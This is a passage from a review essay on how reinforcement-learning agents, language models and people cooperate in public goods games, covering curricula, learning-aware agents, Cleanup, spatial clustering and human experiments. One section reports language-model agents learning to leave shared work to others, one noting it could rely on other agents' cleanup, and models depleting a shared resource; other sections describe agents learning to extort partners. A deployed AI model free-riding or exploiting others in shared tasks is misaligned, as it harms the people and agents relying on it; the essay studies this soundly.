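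The effect of the order is less certain. Random order did less harm than the planned order, but in at least one random-order trial the target game came third, before the players had received all the lessons. Madmoun and Lahlou concede that they put games whose equilibrium is defection first, and that a curriculum starting with cooperation might have worked.

Madmoun and Lahlou compared the curriculum with communication, in which each player sends one word before acting. In a stag hunt, where all four players earn most if everyone cooperates and nobody gains by deviating, one-word messages raised cooperation among four different models from 0% to 96.7%. In the public goods game with a multiplier of 1.6, the messages raised contributions from 48% to 71% but lowered the average payoff from 184.4 to 127.5. Madmoun and Lahlou think that players who announced cooperation became targets for exploitation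 and punishment. With a multiplier of 4.0, messages brought contributions to 100%. At that multiplier, each of the four players gets back exactly what it contributes, as on the grid at r = 5, so players lost nothing by contributing and only needed to coordinate.

### Partners that adapt

Two studies by a team at Google trained agents to cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma by varying their partners. In Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, two cooperators earn 1 each and two defectors earn 0. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector earns 2 and the cooperator loses 1. A player therefore earns one unit more by defecting, whatever the partner does, as on the grid at r = 4.

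Some of their agents are naive learners, which update their policy after each batch of games and treat the partner as part of the environment. Others are learning-aware. These agents remember many successive games, so they can observe how a partner changes, and they learn from the reward they collect over all those games. If B games run in parallel, the credit for one action is

[reward in the rest of this game + reward in all B games of later batches] / B

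A naive learner updates from the whole batch, so an action that affects its update also affects how it plays in every later game. Ordinary policy gradients ignore this effect. When Meulemans and colleagues gave the same network a rule that put too much weight on the current game, the whole group ended up defecting.

Learning-aware agents first learned to extort naive ones. An extorter makes cooperation its partner's best reply but keeps the larger share of the benefit. For example, an extorter might cooperate with probability 0.8 after its partner has cooperated and never after its partner has defected. The partner ends up with nothing if it always defects but averages 0.6 per round if it always cooperates, in which case the extorter averages 1.2.

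When two such extorters meet, each cooperates 0.8 times as often as the other did in the previous round, so cooperation dies out and both earn nothing. But either could earn 0.6 by always cooperating, so both learn to cooperate instead of extorting each other. Meulemans and colleagues observed this when they paired two learning-aware agents that had practised on naive learners. Mixed groups of learning-aware and naive agents also reached cooperation, while groups of only learning-aware agents kept defecting because they had no naive partner whose learning they could observe.

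Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, obtained the same result without separate naive learners. Their agents are sequence models, networks that take in the whole history of a game. Each agent plays half of its 100-round games against another learner and half against a simple partner with five randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Nothing tells the agent which kind of partner it has. Cooperation then develops in these steps:

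1. The simple partners all behave differently, so the agent learns to work out from the first rounds what its partner does and to switch to the best reply. It adapts within a single game, while its weights stay the same.
2. Adapting makes the agent exploitable. Weis and colleagues froze an agent that had learned to adapt and trained a new one against it, and the new agent learned to extort it.
3. They then trained two extorters against each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperation during the game, and the updates to their weights reinforced the change.
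4. In the mixed pool, these pressures act together. The simple partners keep the agents adaptive, and the other learners keep giving them a reason to cooperate.

Two controls support this account. Agents that trained only against another learner ended up defecting, and so did agents that were told whom they were playing. An agent that is told this no longer has to learn from its partner's behaviour, so its partner cannot influence it by behaving differently. The main result held over ten runs, and with both a standard actor-critic method and the method Weis and colleagues designed.

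Both studies explain how cooperation can persist among selfish learners without changing the payoffs, but only for two players. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player punishes only the partner that defected, whereas on the grid, an agent that stops contributing also hurts its other neighbours, who may take it for a defector. Networks given only the last round as input also have little information about what kind of neighbours they have.

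### Cleaning a river so that apples grow

Agents in Cleanup move around a grid world and earn a reward of 1 for each apple they eat. Apples grow in a field, but only if the water supply is clean enough, and waste keeps building up in the water. Cleaning earns nothing by itself and takes an agent away from the apples. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) introduced the game in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* and started every episode with so much waste that no apples could grow.

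Their five agents, each learning independently from the apples it collected, failed to keep the water clean. An agent that cleans shares the resulting apples with everybody and has less time to collect them. It also has trouble discovering that cleaning is useful, because the apples appear later and somewhere else. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a newer benchmark, has its own version of the game in which at least three agents have to clean before any apples grow, so an agent that tries cleaning alone sees no benefit. In the standard public goods game, every contribution immediately raises the whole group's payoffs.

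Hughes and colleagues added inequity aversion, an idea from behavioural economics, to the reward:

reward = apples eaten − α × (average lead of the others) − β × (average lead over the others)

The leads compare how much each agent has eaten recently. The α term resembles envy and the β term guilt. With β = 0.05, an agent 8 apples ahead of all four others loses 0.4 at every step. It can reduce this loss by cleaning, which gives the others more to eat. In groups where all five agents had the guilt term, two cleaned regularly and the group collected far more apples.

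The guilt penalty arrives while the agent is eating, long before the lack of clean water would affect its harvest. This timing mattered, because the benefit disappeared when Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalty. Envy did not help in Cleanup, but it did in a game about overharvesting, where envious agents fined those who took too much. Guilty agents were easy to exploit, so most of the group had to have the guilt term. Guilty agents also need to know what everyone else has eaten. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) removes this requirement by having each agent estimate the others' rewards, applying a model of its own reward to the others' observations.

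*SocialJax* tests PPO in the same kind of world and varies how much each agent's reward depends on the others. The weight in this table is how much an agent values an apple that another agent eats, relative to one it eats itself.

| Weight on others' apples | Return in Clean Up |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 ± 0 |
| 0.25 | 1,260 ± 87 |
| 0.5 | 1,780 ± 340 |
| 0.75 | 1,310 ± 410 |
| 1 | 970 ± 90 |

Selfish PPO agents fail completely, as they do on the grid when r is below 5. A weight of 0.25 on others' apples is enough for agents to clean, but agents that value all apples equally do worse than agents that value their own twice as much as others'. Guo and colleagues think that a fully shared reward makes it hard to tell which agent's actions produced it and lets lazy agents benefit from others' work.

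Selfish learners don't always fail in smaller groups. In the two-agent game of *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026), most independent learners divided the labour, with one doing most of the cleaning and the other eating nearly all the apples. Agents with an added preference for altruism and fairness collected more in total and shared it more evenly. Meulemans and colleagues instead changed the partners in a simplified two-player version. Their learning-aware agents cleaned more equally than agents trained with earlier methods and attacked each other less often. When paired with naive learners, the learning-aware agents got the naive learners to do most of the cleaning.

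Language models can reason about the dilemma from the start, but they may learn from experience to leave the cleaning to others. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, in groups of five copies. The models had to discover which combinations of tools removed which kinds of waste. These hidden rules stayed the same across five trials of up to 400 steps, and the models kept notes from one trial to the next.

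The study measures how widely agents share the work by the effective number of cleaners, which is 1 divided by the sum of their squared shares of the cleaning. For five agents, this is 5 if they all clean equally and 2.5 if one does 60% of the cleaning and the others do 10% each. The number fell over the trials for every model except the small Qwen3.5-4B, which probably took longer to learn how to use the tools. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B still kept both cleaning and returns high, so specialisation need not be harmful. Four other models, including GPT-6 Sol, cleaned less in later trials and earned less. One agent wrote in its notes, "I can rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting."

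In a team of five different models, Claude Opus 5.5 kept cleaning and did a growing share of the work, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B nearly stopped. The mixed team collected more apples than any uniform team except the all-Claude team, but Claude earned much less than it had in that team. Guo and colleagues tested only three sets of hidden rules per model, so small differences between models may be due to chance. In their second game, in which apples regrow only if agents leave some on the trees, every team exhausted the supply, and Claude stopped limiting its harvest when the other models didn't limit theirs.

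### Cooperators that learn where to go

Agents in Cleanup learn to move and to contribute at the same time. In *Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas*, Zhang and Zhao (2026) fix who contributes, so each agent learns only whether to stay, move left or move right. Their world is a ring of 64 patches with 448 permanent cooperators and 192 permanent defectors, an average of ten agents per patch.

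Cooperators produce a resource, all agents consume it, and it spreads slowly to neighbouring patches. If a patch contains U cooperators and n agents in total, its resource level φ changes at the rate

U/20 − (n/20 + 0.001) × φ + exchange with the two neighbouring patches

Agents earn payoff continuously, at these rates:

- for a cooperator, 7φ − 1 − n/20
- for a defector, 6φ − n/20

The 1 is the payoff lost by producing the resource, and n/20 is the payoff lost to crowding. The level φ never exceeds 1, and a defector earns 1 − φ more than a cooperator on the same patch. When everyone is spread evenly, φ is about 0.70, a cooperator earns 3.39 and a defector earns 3.69.

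Each agent has its own Q-table. It observes the resource level and number of agents on its patch, and how both compare with those on the patches to the left and right. Each of these six quantities has three levels, which makes 3⁶ = 729 situations. Agents train for 200 episodes, or about 80,000 decisions each. Zhang and Zhao then freeze the tables and observe how the population moves. They train ten populations independently for each combination of learning rates.

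In the results, clustering is the variance in the number of cooperators per patch divided by the mean number per patch, so random placement gives about 1. Welfare is the sum of everyone's payoffs.

| Who learns (learning rates) | Clustering of cooperators | Populations with travelling bands | Resource benefit | Crowding cost | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody, random movement | 0.94 | 0 of 10 | 2,998 | 352 | 2,199 |
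| Defectors only (0.05) | 0.94 | 0 of 10 | 2,997 | 344 | 2,205 |
| Cooperators only (0.05) | 24.7 | 0 of 10 | 3,066 | 858 | 1,759 |
| Both (0.05 each) | 7.9 | 0 of 10 | 3,001 | 576 | 1,977 |
| Both (cooperators 0.2, defectors 0.05) | 14.7 | 10 of 10 | 3,008 | 777 | 1,783 |
| Both (cooperators 0.05, defectors 0.0125) | 22.6 | 10 of 10 | 3,014 | 967 | 1,599 |

When cooperators learn, they cluster around peaks of the resource. On poor patches they move towards a richer neighbouring patch 71% of the time and away from it 8% of the time. Their arrival adds to the resource there, which attracts more agents. Zhang and Zhao replaced the tables with a simple rule based on these frequencies, and the clusters still formed. When they made moves towards and away from richer patches equally likely, clustering fell to between 0.8 and 1.2.

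Clusters help imitating cooperators survive on a grid, but here they lower welfare. Moving barely changes how much the population consumes, because 448 cooperators produce the same total wherever they are. But crowding costs rise with the square of the number of agents on a patch. Twenty agents split evenly between two patches have a total crowding cost of 10, compared with 20 if they all share one patch. When only cooperators learn, the average resource level around them rises from 0.70 to 0.85, but their payoff falls from 3.38 to 3.23. Each agent responds to its own crowding cost and ignores the cost it adds for others.

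Zhang and Zhao therefore tried a toll during training, equal to the crowding cost an agent imposes on the others in its patch. When both types had a learning rate of 0.05, clustering fell from 7.9 to 1.06 and welfare rose from 1,977 to 2,203, about the same as with random movement. When only cooperators learned, the toll recovered 63% of the loss. In one of the most crowded settings, with learning rates of 0.2 and 0.00625, welfare rose from 781 to 1,617 but stayed well below the level with random movement. The toll covers only crowding, not an agent's effect on the resource.

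If cooperators learn faster than defectors, the clusters can travel around the ring as bands. The agents develop a shared preference for one direction, although nothing in the environment distinguishes left from right. In the populations with travelling bands, 96% of cooperators and 86% of defectors favoured the direction the band moved. Zhang and Zhao removed this preference by averaging each agent's policy with its mirror image. At learning rates of 0.05 and 0.0125, this reduced the number of test runs with travelling bands from all 50 to 2, while clustering hardly fell. Adding a similar amount of random movement also stopped most bands, but it broke up the clusters too.

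The researchers also trained populations with every combination of 15 learning rates for cooperators and 15 for defectors. In every combination where at least half of the populations formed travelling bands, cooperators learned at least twice as fast as defectors. But average welfare was 74 to 1,417 units below the random level in all combinations, including those without travelling bands.

What agents learned depended on their training partners. Trained defectors reduced clustering from 11.0 to 7.9 among cooperators that had learned alongside them. The same defectors increased clustering from 24.7 to 45.6 among cooperators that had trained with randomly moving defectors, and welfare fell from 1,759 to 883.

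Bands appeared and disappeared as training continued. With equal learning rates, clustering reached 20.3 by episodes 1,400 to 1,600, and welfare fell to 1,587, below the level reached when only cooperators learned. The ranking after 200 episodes was therefore temporary, but every population in the longer runs did worse than random movement from episode 20 onwards. The bands also disappeared in all three test populations when Zhang and Zhao raised defectors' resource benefit from 6φ to 6.5φ.

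### How PPO-ACT compares

In PPO-ACT, as in these cases, past training affects what agents do under the current payoffs. Its first phase uses r = 5, where an agent loses nothing by contributing, so a network can learn to cooperate before contributing lowers an agent's payoff. The language models instead began with short games that favour defection. The closest equivalent on the grid would be to train first at r = 4 and then at r = 5. Plain PPO would enter the second phase defecting, and payoffs that favour neither action would do little to change that. Starting the language models with the 4.0 multiplier would test the opposite order, and the test would be better if another model still wrote the lessons.

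Mixing the payoffs during training would probably not work in place of the fixed order. A grid network does not observe r, so alternating between r = 4 and r = 5 gives it an average own return of −0.5 and should teach it to defect. Orzan and colleagues' agents could observe f but still cooperated at f = 1.5 because of what they had learned in other games. A grid network that observed r might likewise cooperate just below r = 5 if its training included enough games with r above 5.

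Varied partners would affect learning throughout training. PPO-ACT starts agents with a cooperative policy, then trains them under payoffs that reward defection. The agents of Weis and colleagues, by contrast, keep cooperating because their partners respond to what they do. Researchers could apply this approach to the grid by giving the networks a memory of several rounds and replacing some agents with ones that follow fixed, randomly chosen rules for responding to their neighbours. If the networks then learned to cooperate at r = 4 without any training at r = 5, this would show that selfish learners can discover cooperation in the standard game, which neither plain PPO nor PPO-ACT has shown.

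## How the models compare with people

In *GRPO-GCC*, Yang and colleagues call their agents' decisions "human-like" and think these decisions closely approximate how people reason about cooperation, but they compare the agents only with other algorithms. Tamura and Morita (2024), in *Analysing public goods games using reinforcement learning*, similarly describe Q-learning as mimicking people who lack the rationality assumed in game theory. Researchers can check such claims against the behaviour of the thousands of people who have played similar games. People's cooperation usually declines slowly, differs a lot from person to person and depends on what their neighbours do. Plain PPO agents show none of these patterns, although some much simpler reinforcement learners show at least the last one.

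### People with fixed neighbours

In *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games* (2010), Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues had 400 students play a prisoner's dilemma for 25 rounds, in groups of 16 on a 4 × 4 grid. Each student chose one action for all four neighbours. Cooperating cost 10 cents per neighbour and gave that neighbour 30 cents. In 15 groups the students kept the same neighbours, and in the other 10 the program reshuffled everyone after each round. About 70% cooperated at first in both versions. Cooperation then declined, with no significant difference between the versions, and no stable clusters of cooperators formed.

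Early in the game, 62% of choices were consistent with copying the most successful neighbour, or with keeping one's own action if it had earned the most. In their 2026 review, Zheng and colleagues attribute these choices to imitation and count the other 38% as a reason to prefer reinforcement learning. But reinforcement learning does not necessarily explain the choices that imitation cannot. Some of the 62% may also not be imitation, because with only two actions, a random choice would match the rule half the time. In the model that Traulsen and colleagues fitted, people imitated in only 24% of their first decisions and chose at random in the rest. The share of imitation rose to about 70% by the end.

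People also often switched strategies when none of their neighbours was using the other one. Defectors with four defecting neighbours started cooperating 25% of the time, and cooperators with four cooperating neighbours defected 28% of the time, though the second figure comes from only 45 cases. Traulsen and colleagues think fixed neighbours did not help cooperation because this random switching breaks up clusters.

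A group of 16 leaves little room for clusters anyway. For *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012), Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues therefore recruited 1,229 people, who all played at once. They placed 625 on a 25 × 25 grid and 604 on a network where people had between 2 and 16 neighbours, a structure that many simulations had predicted would be especially good for cooperation. In both, cooperation fell quickly from about 60% to 40% and then slowly to around 30% over 51 rounds.

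The players' own last actions, combined with those of their neighbours, predicted what they did next. Their neighbours' earnings did not, although the players could see them. People who had just cooperated were more likely to cooperate again if many neighbours had cooperated too, while those who had just defected were, if anything, less likely to cooperate in that case. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues call this "moody" conditional cooperation.

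Suri and Watts (2011), in *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, used a game closer to the one on the grid. In each of 23 online experiments, 24 players decided in each of ten rounds how many of their 10 points to share with five neighbours. The networks ranged from four separate groups of six to a random network, and contributions declined similarly in all of them.

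In 50 further experiments, Suri and Watts replaced four players with programs that always contributed everything or always contributed nothing. People gave more when a neighbouring program contributed everything and less, by a similar amount, when it contributed nothing, so conditional cooperation could lower contributions about as much as raise them. The programs that contributed everything did not raise contributions from people two steps away. People with two of these programs as neighbours gave less than people with one, perhaps because the larger contributions tempted them to free-ride.

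Newer data from *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning* (2023) fit this pattern. Cooperation fell from 69.5% to 42.8% over 15 rounds on fixed networks, and ended at 57.0% when players received random recommendations about which connections to make or break.

### When a fixed network does help

Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014), in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, suspected that most earlier experiments had offered too little benefit. A theory of imitating agents predicts that a fixed network favours cooperation if

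benefit / cost > number of neighbours

where the benefit is what a cooperator gives each neighbour and the cost is what it pays per neighbour. In the experiment by Traulsen and colleagues, the ratio was 3 and everyone had four neighbours, so the theory predicted failure.

Rand and colleagues first placed 109 students on rings, with two neighbours each and a benefit-to-cost ratio of 6. Cooperation stayed high for 50 rounds if the students kept their places, and declined if the researchers shuffled them. They then recruited 1,163 people online for 15-round games, combining ratios of 2, 4 and 6 with 2, 4 and 6 neighbours. Cooperation stabilised in the second half of the game when the ratio exceeded the number of neighbours, and kept falling otherwise. Clusters of cooperators appeared only in the stable games.

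| Experiment | People | Benefit / cost | Neighbours | Cooperation with fixed neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traulsen and colleagues | 400, including shuffled groups | 3 | 4 | declines from 70% |
| Suri and Watts | 24 per game | 2.67 | 5 | declines |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, grid | 625 | 5.67 | 4 | falls from 60% to 30% |
| Rand and colleagues, laboratory | 109, including shuffled groups | 6 | 2 | stays high |

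Rand and colleagues calculated equivalent ratios for the games used by Suri and Watts and by Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, because those games do not have a simple benefit and cost.

Cooperation collapsed on the large grid even though its ratio of 5.67 is above 4. Rand and colleagues point out that Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues ran each network only once, and that their players were high-school students who may have experimented more. Experimenting raises the ratio that cooperators need. In the stable online games, cooperators surrounded by cooperators defected 5.1% of the time, and at that rate the theory requires a ratio of 4.99 for four neighbours instead of 4. A little more experimenting could therefore raise the required ratio above 5.67. This explanation is plausible, but it would be more convincing if someone repeated the large grid with older players.

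The formula's success also does not prove that people imitate high earners. Rand and colleagues suggest that people may instead be willing to cooperate as long as they do not lose by it. When the ratio exceeds the number of neighbours, a cooperator needs only one cooperating neighbour to earn more than zero, which is what everyone earns under full defection.

The same reasoning gives a prediction for the standard grid game. A lone cooperator earns r − 5, and one adjacent cooperator adds 2r/5, so each of the two breaks even at r = 25/7, or about 3.57. Wang and Su derived the same threshold for agents that imitate under death-birth updating. If people on a grid behave as they did on the rings, some cooperation should be stable at r = 4, where every plain PPO agent defects. None of these experiments tested the grid game, and their payoffs were much harsher than those of the grid game at r =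 4, where a contribution gives others 16 times what the contributor loses.

### What people learn from

Researchers disagree about why cooperation declines in most of these games. One explanation is that people are conditional cooperators who are disappointed by free-riders and stop contributing. The other is that many people don't understand the game at first and gradually learn that contributing lowers their earnings.

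Burton-Chellew, Nax and West (2015), in *Payoff-based learning explains the decline in cooperation in public goods games*, compared rules of behaviour across three versions of the game that gave players different amounts of information. The best rule was one for raising one's own income, which fitted all three versions. Under this rule, according to a PsyPost account of the study, players who earned less after changing their contribution reversed direction. Conditional cooperation fitted only the standard version and disappeared when the consequences of contributing were clearer.

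If people learn from their own payoffs, they should learn faster when their own choice accounts for more of what they earn. Burton-Chellew and West (2021), in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, measure this as

influence = own cost / (own cost + most that others can give)

where the own cost is the net loss from contributing fully. In a group of three where each contributed unit returns 0.4 to every member, influence is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.8) = 43%. If each unit returns 0.8, it is only 11%.

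In one experiment, people put virtual money into a "black box" and saw only what came back, without knowing they were playing a game with others. When players had 43% influence over their own payoffs, contributions fell from 46% to 15% in 16 rounds. With 11% or 12% influence, contributions ended just above 50%. Burton-Chellew and West then analysed 237 published public goods games with 17,940 participants. Contributions started at 49% on average and fell by 2.4 percentage points per round, and they fell faster in games where players had more influence. Influence mattered less if players could see what their groupmates earned, which makes the advantage of free-riding obvious.

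Two later experiments support the learning explanation. In *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games* (2022), people learned to earn more even with computer partners that chose at random, so they were not reacting to anyone's selfishness. *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* (2022) separated the effects of seeing one's own payoffs and seeing others' contributions in 616 participants. Contributions declined more when people saw their own payoffs, while seeing others' contributions had little effect. The conditional cooperation account still has supporters, but *The stability of conditional cooperation* (2020) concludes that falling expectations of others alone cannot explain the decline.

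The two explanations are hard to separate from choices alone, because simple learners can look like conditional cooperators. Ezaki, Horita and colleagues (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning Explains Conditional Cooperation and Its Moody Cousin*, simulated agents that cannot observe what others do. Each agent has an aspiration level, which is the payoff that counts as good enough. It becomes more likely to repeat its last action if the payoff was above this level, and less likely if the payoff was below it.

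The payoffs from the 25 × 25 grid show how this produces moodiness. For each cooperating neighbour, a cooperator earned 7 and a defector earned 10. If the aspiration level is 15, a cooperator is satisfied when at least three neighbours cooperate, so it repeats cooperation. A defector is satisfied when at least two cooperate, so it repeats defection, and it becomes more likely to cooperate when fewer than two do. Both appear to respond to their neighbours' actions, but they respond only to whether their own payoff meets the aspiration level.

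Horita, Takezawa and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement learning accounts for moody conditional cooperation behavior*, tested whether reinforcement learning could describe how people play a prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game. Learning models described people's choices about as accurately as a model with moody conditional cooperation built in. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can describe people, but the models used agents with a few adjustable parameters, each learning from its own results.

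### PPO agents beside people

About half of PPO agents cooperate at first, which is similar to the share among people. The agents do so because an untrained network has no preference between the two actions, whereas people's first choices come from habits, expectations and sometimes misunderstandings.

PPO populations nearly always finish at 0% or 100% cooperation, while the people on the large grid were still cooperating about 30% of the time after 51 rounds. The simplest form of imitation, copying the best earner, has the same problem. In *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale* (2010), which had people play on a 13 × 13 grid, simulated agents that followed this rule ended close to full cooperation or at none, never at the human level. Averaging over PPO runs does not solve the problem, because no single population behaves like the average.

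Above r = 5, PPO agents soon all contribute. People are slower to learn that contributing earns them more. Burton-Chellew and West studied 255 participants in ten games where it did, and found that contributions started at about 66% and changed little. The Q-learning baselines that stay below 60% at r = 6 are closer to this human result, but probably only because they explore too much or have not finished learning, so the similar percentage is weak evidence of a similar process.

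A round also differs between the models and the experiments with people. Suri and Watts gave people 30 seconds for most rounds, and at that pace the 10,000 rounds of PPO-ACT would take a person 83 hours. The 40,000 PPO-ACT agents share one network, which learns from all their results. The 1,229 people in the large experiment made about 63,000 decisions while they had fixed neighbours, fewer than PPO agents make in two rounds, and each person learned from only 51 of those decisions.

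PPO agents pool their results, which explains much of why they learn to defect faster than people. On the grid, an agent's influence over its own payoff is (5 − r)/(5 + 3r), which is 27% at r = 2, 14% at r = 3 and 6% at r = 4. People who see only their own payoffs should therefore learn to defect much more slowly at r = 4 than at r = 2. With pooling, the PPO agents' speed should depend much less on r, and at r = 4 they can all be defecting within ten rounds.

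Sharing one network also removes individual differences. On the large grid, some people almost never cooperated and others almost always did. If all of them had followed one policy that cooperated 30% of the time regardless of the situation, about 95% would have cooperated in 17% to 43% of the 51 rounds. A policy that responded to an agent's own last action could spread the agents out further, but it would not create lasting differences in disposition.

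People also respond to their neighbours much more than trained PPO-ACT networks seem to. In the run with a random reset at r = 4, every agent cooperated in the next round, including those with four defecting neighbours. People in Suri and Watts' experiments gave less when just one neighbour gave nothing. The bonus in *GRPO-GCC* may teach agents some sensitivity to neighbours, but the bonus depends on the cooperation rate of the whole population, which the people in these experiments could not see.

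### Reinforcement learning as a tool for theory

A model can be useful without resembling people closely. In *Collective cooperative intelligence*, Barfuss, Flack and colleagues (2025) argue that most models of cooperation give agents very simple rules, while more elaborate simulations often give them rules that nobody has justified. In reinforcement learning, agents work out their own behaviour by learning from the difference between the reward they expected and the one they got. This principle has some basis in psychology, since humans and other animals also learn this way.

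Barfuss and colleagues concede that such simulations are expensive, depend heavily on chance and have so many settings that the results are hard to interpret. They recommend replacing the program, where possible, with equations for its average behaviour. In one of their examples, learning multiplies the probability of each action by

exp(learning rate × prediction error)

and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

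On the grid, this means that the choice of algorithm can greatly change how long cooperation lasts. At r = 4, if agents consider only the present round, their log-odds of cooperating fall by the learning rate every round, however cooperative they are. With a learning rate of 1, a population that cooperates with probability p = 0.999 would drop to 0.5 in seven rounds. A simple policy-gradient learner, whose log-odds change by p(1 − p)(r − 5), would take about 1,000. Both learn from the same payoffs and end up defecting. Cooperation may therefore survive for so long in PPO-ACT largely because it uses policy gradients, and the result may not hold for other learners, let alone people.

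Barfuss and Meylahn (2023), in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, used this approach to find out which parts of a learning rule produce cooperation. Their two agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma and base each move on the previous round. Cooperation depended on giving weight to future rewards, exploring little and learning slowly, but chance fluctuations in the learning process also contributed. These results suggest what to test in people, such as whether slow learners cooperate more, without assuming that people use the same algorithm.

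### What a simulation would have to predict

A PPO model has to do more than reproduce the average cooperation curve, which Traulsen and colleagues did with imitation, random choices and two fitted numbers. Because a PPO model has thousands of weights and a learning rate that can stretch or compress the curve, researchers would have to fix its settings on one set of experiments and then predict others. The model should predict how fast cooperation declines across group sizes and returns, and when shuffling the neighbours makes a difference. Its agents should vary as much as people do. It would also have to do better than the aspiration learners, which are much simpler.

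A new experiment could be more decisive than existing data if people played the standard grid game at r = 4, some from the start and others after 20 rounds at r = 5. Plain PPO predicts that the first group will end up defecting, while the results on rings suggest that some stable cooperation is possible. PPO-ACT predicts more cooperation in the second group, but so does conditional cooperation, since people who have just seen their neighbours contribute have a reason to keep contributing.

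Adding a few computer players that always defect would distinguish between these two explanations. Conditional cooperators next to these defectors should contribute less within a few rounds. If people had learned to cooperate the way the PPO-ACT networks apparently did, they would keep contributing.
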